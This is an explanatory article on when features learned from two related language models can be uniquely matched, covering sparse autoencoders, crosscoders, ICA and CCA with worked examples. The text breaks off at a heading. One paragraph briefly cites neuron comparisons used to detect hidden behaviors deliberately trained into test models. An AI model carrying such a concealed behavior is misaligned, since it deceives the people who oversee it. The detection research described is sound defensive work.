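# When learned features can be uniquely matched across two related models

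## What it means for features to be determined across two models

A language model is a neural network that passes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, and predicts the next word from the last list. The list a layer produces for one input is that layer's activation, a vector with up to several thousand entries. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside such networks. Researchers often break activations into features, which are properties of the input such as "mentions a cat" or "is written in French", and study those instead of the raw numbers.

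Researchers also learn features from two models at once, such as a base model and the chat version made from it, two snapshots from one training run, or two models from different companies. They usually produce one list of features that both models represent and another of features that only one model represents. These lists are informative only if the activations and the researchers' stated assumptions allow just one answer. If a very different pair of lists fits the same activations equally well, the published pair may reflect only the random seed or a detail of the training objective. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data and the stated assumptions would determine its value, apart from harmless ambiguities such as the order of a list.

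### Activations as sums of features

Most of this work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as f(x) = Az(x), where f(x) is the activation on input x, the columns of the matrix A are the feature directions, and z(x) lists how strongly each feature is present. The activation on a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon would then be a weighted sum of directions for tennis, each player, a championship match, England and so on. Almost every other entry of z(x) would be zero, which makes z(x) sparse.

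There are probably far more properties worth representing than a layer has dimensions. Under the superposition hypothesis, the layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h = f_1 − f_2. If h is 1, the first feature is on, and if h is −1, the second is on. A value of 0 normally means that both are off. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel and h is again 0. If each is on independently for one input in a hundred, that happens once in ten thousand inputs, and a decoder that reads the positive and negative parts of h separately recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear decoder recovers at most 50%, however rare the features are. The features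 can share a dimension because they are sparse, but recovering them accurately requires a nonlinear decoder.

Both premises are in dispute. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its original evidence for superposition, and that architectural problems and weak tools made the late layers of a well-known image model look like arbitrary mixtures. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what single neurons add to a language model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. These results are mainly about neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also doubts that neurons are in superposition but still expects it in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Comparisons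 of two models often use the residual stream, so they probably still face the problem of overlapping directions even if the critics are right about neurons.

Hewitt (2026) challenges the linear premise in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, using steering vectors trained to change a model's behavior when added to its activations. Vectors in a single direction steered a model toward four different tasks, depending on their length. In another experiment, two vectors each steered toward a task of their own, but their sum steered toward an unrelated third. Hewitt anticipates the objection that vectors optimized in this way are unnatural and asks the objector to define "natural" first, which seems fair. Still, the experiments test how later layers respond to an added vector, whereas f(x) = Az(x) describes how activations vary from input to input. That description could be accurate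 even if the response is badly nonlinear. Shi and colleagues treat the recovery of a direction and its causal role in the model's behavior as separate levels of claim.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a real network nobody hands the researcher A or z(x). The usual tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as sparse sums. In the notation of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), it works in two steps. An encoder computes a code

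z = ReLU(W_enc h + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and z has more entries than the activation h. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … of learned directions, which together form the dictionary. Each learned unit, with its entry in the code and its direction, is a latent. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the standard training objective: the average of the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute values in the code. The second term, the sparsity penalty, pushes the network to explain each activation with few latents, and the researcher chooses λ.

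Ideally, every latent would correspond to one feature. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts recovery as complete if the code equals the true features after reordering, and it allows extra latents that stay at zero because nobody knows the true number of features in advance. A low reconstruction error does not establish that recovery is complete. If two features always occur together in the training text, one latent for the pair reconstructs the activations as well as two separate latents would. Peng and colleagues use this case to explain why any recovery guarantee needs an assumption about the data. They also prove that the efficient sparse dictionary is unique up to order if the features are sparse enough, their directions are spread out enough, and their combinations are varied enough.

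Latents that are easy to interpret are also weak evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

### One equation for two models

To compare models A and B, a researcher feeds the same text to both and records the two activations, h_A and h_B. These are paired activations. The common model for them is

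h_A = S_A s + P_A a

h_B = S_B s + P_B b

The vector s holds the strengths of the features that both models share, a holds those of the features exclusive to A, and b holds those of the features exclusive to B. The columns of the matrices are the features' directions. For example, column 7 of S_A is the direction of shared feature 7 in model A, and column 7 of S_B is its direction in model B. The two columns can differ, and the models may even have different numbers of dimensions. Feature 7 is shared because a single number, s_7, sets its strength in both models.

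The equation predates its use on language models. Pandeva and Forré (2022), in *Multi-View Independent Component Analysis with Shared and Individual Sources*, studied it with added noise for problems such as combining gene-expression measurements from two laboratories, where some variation comes from biology common to both datasets and some from the conditions of one experiment. They call each set of measurements a view. With language models, the views are the two models' activations, and one way to fit the equation is with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder with one shared code and a separate decoder for each model.

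Whether the equation has a unique solution breaks down into three questions:

1. Features: do the data fix the individual features inside one model?

2. Matching: do the data fix which feature of A corresponds to which feature of B?

3. Division: do the data fix which features are shared and which are exclusive?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Suppose a researcher records A on one set of texts and B on a different set, and recovers the features of each model perfectly. If two features have the same distribution of strengths, the recordings can't show which of them in A matches which in B. Pairing the activations, by recording both models on the same texts, resolves this because matched features rise and fall together.

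Reconstruction alone can't determine which features are shared and which are exclusive to one model. Any shared feature can be replaced with two copies, one labeled exclusive to A and the other exclusive to B, with the same strength on every input, and both models' activations will be reconstructed exactly as before. Ruling this out requires either assuming that exclusive features are statistically independent across the models or using an objective that penalizes the second copy. With such an objective, whether a feature counts as shared depends partly on the size of the penalty.

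A milder version concerns what an exclusive feature contains. One can redefine B's exclusive feature as b' = b + cs, for any number c, and subtract the same amount from the shared part:

h_B = (S_B − cP_B) s + P_B b'

The fit is again perfect, but the "exclusive" feature now carries shared information. Assuming that exclusive features are independent of shared ones forces c back to zero. Mixing some of b into s fails even without this assumption whenever A's activations determine s, because h_A contains no information about b. The shared part can therefore be determined under weaker assumptions than the exclusive part, although researchers comparing models are often looking for the exclusive part.

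### How much remains open

In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) describe degrees of identifiability by the group of transformations that an analysis cannot exclude, where a smaller group means a stronger result.

| Ambiguity that remains | Changes that fit equally well | What a researcher can still assert |
|---|---|---|
| Invertible linear map | Stretching, shearing and mixing all features | Which information the features carry jointly, and in how many dimensions |
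| Rotation | Turning all features together, with lengths and angles kept | Also how near or far apart any two inputs lie |
| Signed permutation | Renumbering features and flipping their signs | Each single feature |

Reflections belong with rotations in the middle row. Determining features up to a signed permutation is about the best one can hope for, because the data don't determine the order of the features or whether a horizontal coordinate should increase to the left or to the right. Scale is often undetermined too, because doubling a feature's strength and halving the length of its direction vector changes nothing. Researchers usually fix the scale by convention, for instance by giving every feature a variance of one. In the two-model equation, the two models share each feature's strength, so rescaling it changes both decoder directions by the same factor and leaves the ratio of their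 lengths, the relative decoder norm, unchanged.

Some methods narrow the set of transformations that could relate the two models' features. Whitening transforms the data so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which reduces an unknown invertible linear map to an unknown rotation. Independent component analysis (ICA) then looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible. Under suitable conditions, this leaves only the order and signs of the coordinates undetermined (a signed permutation).

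An analysis that reaches the last row, perhaps with scale also undetermined, has component identifiability, meaning that the data determine each feature individually. Block identifiability is weaker because the data determine a group of features only as a whole, and the features within it can still mix. If the shared features form an identified block of 50 dimensions, a researcher can say that the two models share 50 dimensions of information and can test whether a given property is part of that block. The researcher cannot conclude from this result that both models have a feature for sarcasm, because that claim requires component identifiability.

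Blocks of features can also be estimated more reliably than individual features when data is limited. Richard, Ablin and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Independent Component Analysis for Multi-Subject Neuroimaging*, looked for responses common to several people's brain recordings. One standard method finds these responses by solving an eigenvalue problem. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a slight error in the estimated covariances can completely mix the corresponding components. But the space spanned by the leading components barely changes, provided a clear gap separates their eigenvalues from the rest.

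Nelson and colleagues also distinguish statistical from structural identifiability. Both concern the parameter settings that minimize a model's loss on unlimited data. A representation is statistically identifiable up to rotation if the representations from any two of these solutions differ only by a rotation. It is structurally identifiable up to rotation if the representation from every solution differs only by a rotation from the true factors that generated the data. Both definitions allow a small error ε, and the larger or smaller groups in the table can replace rotations. When ε is zero, structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because two solutions that both match the true factors up to rotation also match each other.

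Features can be statistically identifiable without being the true ones. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a familiar example. It finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. If the variances along these directions all differ, PCA returns the same directions on every run, up to sign, but they are wrong if the true feature directions are not perpendicular. Agreement between repeated trainings of a sparse autoencoder is therefore evidence only of statistical identifiability.

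Two training runs can disagree even when the features are uniquely determined, because the definitions assume perfect minimizers on unlimited data and a real run can stop in a poor solution. *Dead Salmons* distinguishes estimation error, meaning variation across seeds, datasets and settings, from non-identifiability, in which incompatible explanations fit equally well. More data and better optimization reduce estimation error but not non-identifiability, which calls for stronger assumptions or a different kind of measurement.

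### An example with a fixed map and arbitrary features

Suppose two models share two features and have no exclusive ones. Call the features formality (s_1) and technicality (s_2). Across texts each follows a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, with mean zero and variance one, and they are independent. Model A stores them along its two axes, and model B does the same at twice the size:

h_A = (s_1, s_2)

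h_B = (2s_1, 2s_2) = 2h_A

Now define two other features by turning these through 45 degrees:

t_1 = (s_1 + s_2)/√2

t_2 = (s_2 − s_1)/√2

Rotating the decoder directions by 45° in both models gives t_1 the direction (1, 1)/√2 and t_2 the direction (−1, 1)/√2 in model A, with both doubled in model B. A text with formality 3 and technicality 1 has activation (3, 1) in A and (6, 2) in B. Its code after the rotation is about (2.83, −1.41), and multiplying that code by the new directions gives the same two activations. The same holds for every text and every angle. A rotation R changes the code from s to Rs and the decoders from S_A and S_B to S_A Rᵀ and S_B Rᵀ. Because RᵀR is the identity matrix, the activations are still S_A s and S_B s.

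Both pairs satisfy the assumptions, because any rotation of two independent Gaussians with equal variance gives two independent Gaussians with that same variance. A sparsity penalty doesn't favor either pair if the code may take negative values, since |t_1| + |t_2| and |s_1| + |s_2| have the same average, about 1.6. Richard and colleagues prove a more general version with noise. If two Gaussian components have the same noise level as each other within every view, rotating them together leaves all the covariances unchanged, and for Gaussian data the covariances are the only information available for identifying the components.

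The map between the models is nevertheless fully determined. It is S_B times the inverse of S_A, so the rotation cancels again and the map is always multiplication by 2. Every latent in every rotated dictionary therefore has a relative decoder norm of 2. One researcher could report that B represents formality twice as strongly as A, and another could report the same of "formal technical prose". Both would be right about the factor of two, but it would not be evidence that their features are real units of either model.

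The division into shared and exclusive features can be ambiguous too. Suppose model B in the example drops technicality, so that h_B is the single number s_1. Formality is now shared and technicality is exclusive to A. The description in terms of t_1 and t_2 still reproduces both activations perfectly, but each latent has a decoder of length 1 in A and about 0.71 in B. Judged by decoder norms, both latents look shared and no exclusive feature appears. Pandeva and Forré's theorem excludes this solution by requiring each model's feature directions to be linearly independent, which two directions in B's single dimension cannot be. But a layer in superposition has more features than dimensions, so it always violates this condition.

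Sparsity can take its place. If formality and technicality were each absent from most texts, many texts would have codes like (3, 0), with a penalty of 3. Rotating that code gives about (2.12, −2.12) and raises the penalty to 4.24, so the original axes are preferred.

### What a claim about a new feature depends on

Someone might say that a fine-tuned model has a new feature for medical advice because one latent fires on medical questions, and its decoder vector is long in the fine-tuned model but close to zero in the base model.

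If the data do not fix the individual features, "medical advice" may come from one of many equally good ways to divide a block, and another training run could return different latents with different labels. If the data do not fix the matching, the base model may also represent medical advice, but along a direction that the analysis paired with something else or spread over several latents. If the data do not fix which features are shared, the near-zero decoder in the base model may come from an objective that gave each model its own copy of a shared feature. A researcher who has answered only one of the three questions cannot tell these cases from a feature that fine-tuning created.

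Neurons in a model and its fine-tuned version can be matched by their position in the architecture, without learning a matching. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model to look for hidden behaviors deliberately trained into test models. The method requires a common ancestor. Renumbering the neurons of a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged, so in two networks trained separately from scratch, neuron 2,760 in a layer of one has no special relation to neuron 2,760 in the same layer of the other. Even with a common ancestor, the shared number only identifies which neurons to compare, and whether a neuron still does the same job after fine-tuning has to be measured.

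## Two models as linear mixtures of independent sources

The two-model equation has a unique solution only under assumptions about the features. A classical assumption is that features are statistically independent, meaning that knowing the strength of one tells you nothing about the strengths of the others. Independent component analysis (ICA), the step that follows whitening, relies on this assumption. For a single model, ICA writes the activation as x = As, the same weighted sum of feature directions as before. Statisticians call the feature strengths in s the sources and A the mixing matrix.

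### Why independence fixes the directions

Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, presented ICA as an extension of principal component analysis, which makes coordinates uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. With 100 sources in 100 dimensions, the mixing matrix A has 10,000 unknown entries. If every source has variance one, the covariance matrix of x equals AAᵀ and supplies only 5,050 separate equations. Whitening uses these equations to determine A up to a rotation, which has 4,950 free angles that the covariances do not constrain.

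Requiring independence can rule out mixtures that pass every test based on covariances. Suppose two independent sources, s_1 and s_2, each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their sum and difference divided by √2, which are t_1 and t_2 from the earlier example, pass those tests because they are uncorrelated and have variance one. But t_2 is zero when s_1 and s_2 are equal, and t_1 is zero when they differ, so exactly one of the two is always zero. They are therefore dependent, and ICA rejects them. Formality and technicality were Gaussian, so rotating them by any angle would give sources that also pass the independence test.

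The difference shows up in a statistic called the fourth cumulant. For a source with mean zero and variance one, it is the average of s⁴ minus 3, which gives −2 for the ±1 sources and 0 for a Gaussian. The mixture cos θ · s_1 + sin θ · s_2 has a fourth cumulant of cos⁴θ times that of s_1 plus sin⁴θ times that of s_2. For the ±1 sources, this rises from −2 at the true axes to −1 halfway between them, so a researcher can find the axes by looking for the angles where it is lowest. For two Gaussians, it is 0 at every angle. Some non-Gaussian sources also have a fourth cumulant of zero, but the uniqueness result still covers them because it requires only non-Gaussianity, as Forré (2026) points out in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*.

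Comon's theorem applies when the mixing matrix A is square and invertible and the sources are independent and not constant. In that case, A is unique, up to the order and scale of its columns, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. Wang and Seigal (2026), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, trace this to the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. By that theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums must be Gaussian.

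Suppose a second analysis of the same data also returns independent sources, each a weighted sum of the true ones. Because these sums are independent, a true source that contributes to two of them must be Gaussian, so every non-Gaussian source appears in exactly one. The sources can still be matched if only one is Gaussian, because a rotation has to mix at least two. If two are Gaussian, any rotation of that pair leaves the distribution of x unchanged.

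For language models, the condition limiting Gaussian sources is probably the easiest to meet. The distribution of a feature that is absent from 99% of texts has a tall spike at zero, so it is far from Gaussian. Independence is harder to defend, and so is the requirement that a layer has no more features than dimensions.

### More sources than dimensions

Under superposition, A has more columns than rows, which statisticians call the overcomplete case. Wang and Seigal report that if no source is Gaussian, the mixing matrix is still unique up to order and scale, provided no two columns lie along the same line. A single Gaussian source can now affect uniqueness, but they prove that a mixing matrix with no special structure and I dimensions is still unique with one Gaussian source if there are at most I(I − 1)/2 sources in total, which is 499,500 for a layer with 1,000 dimensions.

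When A is overcomplete, meaning it has more columns than rows, knowing the feature directions exactly doesn't determine how strongly each feature is present in a given text. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in a two-dimensional layer, and a text produces the activation (3, 3). The strengths could be (3, 3, 0), (1, 1, 2) or (0, 0, 3), because adding any amount to the first two and subtracting it from the third gives the same activation. If the columns of A were linearly independent, a researcher could recover the sources by multiplying x by a left inverse of A, but an overcomplete matrix has no left inverse. A sparsity penalty would choose (0, 0, 3), but this assumes that few features are active in the individual text, which doesn't follow from the sources being independent across texts.

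For the same three directions, Wang and Seigal prove that if the third source is Gaussian, its direction can change from (1, 1) to (1, 2) without changing the distribution of x, if the other two sources also change suitably. Those two sources are non-Gaussian and can compensate by gaining or losing Gaussian parts.

The condition on collinear columns also excludes the one-number layer described earlier, h = f_1 − f_2. Its two directions, 1 and −1, lie on the same line, so ICA treats h as a single source. The decoder that recovered both features from h relied on the features being rarely on together and never negative.

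### Shared and exclusive sources

A researcher with two models could run ICA on each and then pair up the sources that rise and fall together. Pandeva and Forré prove that under suitable assumptions a joint analysis has only one answer, including the answer to how many sources the models share. They put the noise on the sources, before mixing:

h_A = M_A (z_A + n_A)

h_B = M_B (z_B + n_B)

Here z_A lists the shared strengths s followed by the exclusive strengths a, and z_B lists s followed by b. M_A contains the shared and exclusive directions of model A side by side, and n_A is noise. The theorem makes four assumptions:

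- In each model, the directions are linearly independent, so there are at most as many sources as dimensions.
- All sources are independent of one another, including A's exclusive sources from B's, and each has mean zero and variance one.
- Every source is non-Gaussian.
- The noise is Gaussian, independent of the sources, and equally strong for every source in a model, though its strength may differ between models.

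Any two solutions that fit the same data then agree on the number of shared sources, the number of exclusive sources in each model, and every direction up to order and sign. They also agree on the noise level and on the distribution of each source. Because of the noise, they may not recover the exact strength of a source on a particular text.

The proof first considers each model separately. A sum of independent terms can be Gaussian only if every term is Gaussian, so a non-Gaussian source stays non-Gaussian after adding independent Gaussian noise. A Comon-type theorem for a single view then shows that each direction in one solution is a multiple of a direction in the other. Because the directions within each solution are linearly independent, no two can match the same direction in the other solution, so both solutions have the same number of sources.

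The two solutions must also have the same number of shared sources. If one had more, some source it counts as shared would be exclusive to A in the other. That source would then have to be independent of everything in B, which contradicts its correlation with a component of B as a shared source. This step depends on the assumption that exclusive sources are independent across models.

The scale of the directions remains to be determined. Within a model, every source has the same variance and the same noise, so a rival solution can only rescale all of that model's directions by a common factor. Pandeva and Forré compare the covariances between views and find that if the rival multiplies the directions in one view by λ, it must divide those in each other view by λ. With three or more views, λ must be 1 or −1 because this condition holds for every pair. With two views, λ is unconstrained, so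 the relative decoder norm of a shared feature could change by a factor of λ², which would be a serious problem when comparing two language models.

The assumption of non-Gaussianity removes this ambiguity in scale. Let y_A and y_B be the noisy strengths of one shared source in the two models, so that each equals s plus Gaussian noise. In the rival solution, y_A is λ times a new source plus noise, and y_B is the same new source divided by λ, plus noise. The new source cancels from y_A − λ²y_B, leaving only Gaussian noise. In the original solution, this difference equals (1 − λ²)s plus Gaussian noise. If s is non-Gaussian, the two can agree only when λ² is 1. One non-Gaussian shared source is enough to fix the scale for both models.

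Sources that are uniquely determined with unlimited data can still be hard to estimate from a finite sample. In simulations with two noiseless views, 100 sources per view and 1,000 samples, Pandeva and Forré's algorithm, given the correct number of shared sources, recovered the mixing matrices almost exactly once about half of the sources were shared. When that number is unknown, they fit the model with several candidate values and check on held-out data how closely the views agree about each supposedly shared source. Disagreement stays low up to the true number and then rises, because the algorithm starts pairing unrelated sources. On gene-expression data from two laboratories, covering 3,994 genes, this procedure found four shared sources. The check has to use held-out data because, on the training data, the score was best for the smallest number they tried.

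The noise assumption is less restrictive than it looks if features are exactly zero on some fraction of texts. Forré calls a source Gaussian-free if one cannot split off an independent Gaussian part from it. He proves that when all sources are Gaussian-free and their directions are linearly independent, a single view determines the sources' distributions up to order, scale and a constant shift, whatever the covariance of the added Gaussian noise. Sparse features of this kind are always Gaussian-free, because a variable with an independent Gaussian part never takes a single value with positive probability. They therefore satisfy the strictest distributional condition in this theory, although superposition still violates the requirement that directions be linearly independent.

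### Gaussian sources and the covariance between models

Paired activations can determine directions even when every source is Gaussian. Let

h_A = (s + a, s − a)

h_B = (s + b, 2s)

where s, a and b are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one. In model A, the shared feature has the direction (1, 1) and the exclusive feature has the direction (1, −1). Both coordinates of h_A have variance 2, and their covariance is 1 − 1 = 0. The covariance matrix is therefore 2I, twice the identity matrix. A's activations form a round cloud with no preferred direction, and no analysis of A alone could find the features.

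The cross-covariance matrix contains the covariance of each coordinate of A with each coordinate of B. The exclusive features do not contribute to it, because a is independent of everything in B and b is independent of everything in A. Both rows of the matrix are (1, 2), so it is the product of the column (1, 1) and the row (1, 2), which are the directions of the shared feature in A and in B. The matrix therefore has rank one, and its factors are unique except that one can multiply the column by any nonzero λ and divide the row by λ.

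In this example, the covariances within each model also determine λ, provided that each model has exactly one exclusive source and no noise. If the shared direction in A is (λ, λ), subtracting its contribution from 2I leaves a matrix with 2 − λ² on the diagonal and −λ² off it. A single exclusive source can produce that matrix only if its determinant, 4 − 4λ², is zero, so λ² is 1. The remaining matrix is then the outer product of (1, −1) with itself, so A's exclusive direction is (1, −1). The same subtraction in B gives (1, 0) as its exclusive direction. The covariances alone therefore determine all four directions, even though every source is Gaussian.

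Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is the standard method for finding such shared quantities. Hotelling introduced it in 1936 to find the weighted sums of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly with each other (Karakasis and Saad, 2026, *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*). Half the sum of A's coordinates equals s, and so does half of B's second coordinate. Their correlation is therefore one, and CCA finds them regardless of the shared feature's size, even if it is the weakest feature in both models.

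A second shared source brings the rotation back. Give both models a third coordinate that contains another independent Gaussian, r:

h_A = (s + a, s − a, r)

h_B = (s + b, 2s, r)

The cross-covariance now has rank two and fixes a plane in each model, spanned in A by (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). But we can replace s and r with (s + r)/√2 and (r − s)/√2 without changing any covariance. The directions in A then become (1, 1, 1)/√2 and (−1, −1, 1)/√2, and those in B become (1, 2, 1)/√2 and (−1, −2, 1)/√2. In the terms of the previous section, the two models share an identified block of two dimensions but no identified features inside it. The first version avoided this ambiguity only because its shared block had one dimension.

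### Noise that differs between views

One way to resolve the ambiguity is to use differences in how noisy each source is in each view, as Richard and colleagues do in Shared ICA. In their model, view i is A_i(s + n_i), where A_i is a square, invertible mixing matrix and n_i is Gaussian noise. All views share the sources s. The noise represents both measurement error and individual departures from the common response, and its variance can differ across sources and views.

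With three or more views, the condition is that no two Gaussian sources have the same list of noise variances across the views. Non-Gaussian sources may share a list. If the condition holds, all mixing matrices are unique up to one common reordering and change of signs. Richard and colleagues prove this by comparing the covariances between every pair of views, which shows that any two solutions differ by the same rotation in every view. Comon's theorem rules out rotations that involve non-Gaussian sources. A rotation that mixes two Gaussian sources would make their noise correlated in any view where their noise variances differ, which the model doesn't allow. The rotation described earlier shows that the condition is also necessary.

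With only two views, an all-Gaussian model needs a stricter condition. Richard and colleagues add one to each of a source's two noise variances, multiply the results, and require a different product for every source. Suppose one source has noise variance 1 in A and 3 in B, while another has 3 in A and 1 in B. Their lists of noise variances differ, but both products are 8. Each source then has a correlation of 1/√8, or about 0.35, between its noisy versions in the two views, so the covariances determine the two sources only up to a rotation. A third view would remove this ambiguity, even if both sources were equally noisy in it.

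In the two-view case, different products make the directions of Gaussian sources unique but don't determine the relative decoder norm, which was determined for the non-Gaussian sources above. A Gaussian source's direction vector can grow by some factor in A and shrink by the same factor in B, with the noise levels changing to compensate.

Nearly equal noise levels make separation harder with finite data. *Separation Is a Riesz Energy* (2026) treats a related problem, in which Gaussian sources have different variances in different environments. It represents each source as a point whose coordinates are its variances and shows that the spread of these points determines how much data is needed to separate the sources. In a simulation by Richard and colleagues with five views and four sources, two sources were Gaussian with different noise levels and two were non-Gaussian with equal noise levels.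 Only their maximum-likelihood method, which uses both noise differences and non-Gaussianity, separated all four reliably. Pandeva and Forré also combine these ideas in an appendix. With at least three views, they allow Gaussian shared sources if their variances differ, but they then require non-Gaussian exclusive sources and assume the number of shared sources is known.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. Brain recordings contain measurement noise, while a language model's activation is essentially a fixed function of its input, so the differences that Shared ICA needs would have to come from the models themselves. For instance, one model might track formality closely and the other only roughly. These differences would also have to be Gaussian and independent across features, and there is little reason to expect that.

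### When exclusive features depend on shared ones

Independence between shared and exclusive features is a strong assumption in text. Return to the two-dimensional example and let s be the strength of medical content. Let a be a feature for dosage advice that only model A has. Dosage advice occurs mostly in medical texts, so suppose that s and a have a correlation of 0.5. One can then write

a = 0.5s + 0.87e

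where e is the part of dosage advice that medical content doesn't predict, again with variance one. Substituting this into h_A = (s + a, s − a) gives

h_A = (1.5, 0.5)s + 0.87(1, −1)e

As with the redefinition b' = b + cs in the previous section, both descriptions fit perfectly.

| | Exclusive feature a | Exclusive feature e |
|---|---|---|
| Its correlation with s | 0.5 | 0 |
| Direction of s in A | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) |
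| Decoder length of s in A relative to B | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Exclusive strength when h_A = (3, 1) | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, where the text has medical content of strength 2 and dosage advice of strength 1, one researcher reports that A's exclusive feature is active and another that it is absent. A method that assumes independence will return e, since the cross-covariance is now the product of (1.5, 0.5) and (1, 2). That answer is reproducible, but it depends on a convention that assigns everything predictable from s to the shared part. This is still true if s and e are independent and non-Gaussian, although ICA then finds e with more confidence.

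The two descriptions still agree on the strength of the medical content and on the line (1, −1) along which the exclusive direction lies. *Nonlinear Multiview Analysis* (Lyu and Fu, 2019) restates a theorem that explains why. In a noiseless linear model with linearly independent directions, CCA recovers the space spanned by the shared sources as long as no source's record across the samples is an exact weighted sum of the others' records. The sources can therefore be correlated, even at 0.99.

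Separating the individual features inside a block requires more than this, but less than full independence. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, study pairwise mean independence, under which knowing one source doesn't change the expected value of another. Two such sources can still tend to be large on the same inputs, as long as their signs remain unpredictable. If the sources meet this condition and are otherwise sufficiently general, the mixing matrix is still unique up to order and scale. If the condition fails in one direction for even one pair, they show that uniqueness is generally lost for methods based on a higher-order cumulant. Feature strengths in language models are usually assumed to be zero or positive. Two such features that occur together more often than chance typically violate the condition, because seeing one raises the expected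 strength of the other.

Correlation between the two models' exclusive features affects the count of shared ones. If s and a are again independent, but a and b have a correlation of ρ, the rows of the cross-covariance matrix become (1 + ρ, 2) and (1 − ρ, 2), and its determinant is 4ρ. Unless ρ is zero, the rank is two, and a researcher who counts shared features by rank will report a second one. At ρ = 1 that would be right, because a and b would be the same feature. For ρ between 0 and 1, whether it is right depends on the definition of "shared". Pandeva and Forré assume there are no such correlations and leave them for future work, noting that they are more realistic.

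Karakasis and Saad set out two definitions from information theory of what two views have in common, and the results differ here. Gács and Körner counted only what can be computed from either view alone. Under that definition, the models share only s for any ρ below 1. Wyner used the amount of information a hidden variable must carry to make the two views independent once its value is known. Such a variable has to account for the correlation between a and b as well as for s, so the common part is larger.

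Noise makes it harder to avoid choosing between one shared feature and two related ones. If both models record the same Gaussian feature of variance one, each with independent noise of variance one, the two noisy versions have a correlation of 0.5. Two Gaussian features, one exclusive to each model, with the same variances and a correlation of 0.5 have the same joint distribution, so no amount of data can distinguish the two cases.

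## Two models as nonlinear mixtures of shared and private sources

All the results so far assume that both models represent every feature as a direction. Suppose a feature s, the sentiment of a text, runs from −1 for a furious complaint to 1 for high praise, with s and −s equally common. Model A stores it as the single number s, but model B stores it as a point on a curve, (s, s²). B's second coordinate is large for strong feelings of either kind and near zero for neutral texts. Since s and s² are uncorrelated, a linear method such as CCA matches B's first coordinate with A and treats the second as exclusive to B. A researcher might then report the second coordinate as a new feature, "emotional intensity", even though it can be computed from s, which A also stores.

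If a feature must be a straight direction, B has gained one, but if features can be curved, the two models share one feature and B has none of its own. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries are linear by design.

To drop the assumption, we can replace the matrices of the two-model equation with functions:

h_A = f_A(s, a)

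h_B = f_B(s, b)

As before, s holds the shared features, and a and b hold the exclusive ones, often called private in this literature. The functions f_A and f_B are unknown but smooth, with smooth inverses, so A's activation determines both s and a.

### Independence is no longer enough

For a single model, Comon's theorem makes independent non-Gaussian sources unique when the mixing is linear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that no similar result holds for nonlinear mixing. To see why, let formality (s_1) and technicality (s_2) again be independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−r²/2), where r² = s_1² + s_2², so it depends only on a text's distance r from the origin.

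Suppose we rotate each text's code by 90° times r², where r is its distance from the origin. Texts at the same distance turn by the same angle. The rotation preserves every text's distance from the origin and doesn't stretch any area, so the density is unchanged and the new coordinates, t_1 and t_2, are still independent Gaussians with variance one. For texts with technicality 0, a formality of 1 now gives the code (0, 1), a formality of 2 still gives (2, 0), and a formality of 3 gives (0, 3). Because the rotation is smooth and invertible, a modified f_A that first undoes it reproduces every activation exactly. In the linear case the rival solutions differed by a fixed angle, but here the angle can be any smooth function of r².

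Assuming non-Gaussian sources doesn't remove the ambiguity. If each source has a continuous distribution, one can replace every value with the Gaussian value at the same percentile, apply the swirl, and convert back to the original distributions. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) concludes that independence is too weak an assumption whatever the distributions of the sources. It also points out that many deep generative models assume Gaussian sources, which adds the rotation ambiguity found in the linear case.

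A construction by Darmois from the early 1950s produces independent coordinates from any continuous activation. For a two-dimensional activation, the first new coordinate is the percentile of h_1 among all texts, and the second is the percentile of h_2 among texts with the same h_1. The second is uniformly distributed at every value of the first, so the two are independent. But the first coordinate is only h_1 on a new scale, even if h_1 mixes many features, and starting from h_2 gives a different pair. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) therefore treats finding independent components and recovering the sources as different problems in the nonlinear case.

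Even when the features are unique, the data don't determine whether a feature is s, eˢ, or some other invertible function of s alone. This ambiguity replaces the ambiguity of scale in the linear case. There, a relative decoder norm could express that B represents formality twice as strongly as A, but the nonlinear case has no equivalent comparison.

### An observed variable that changes the features

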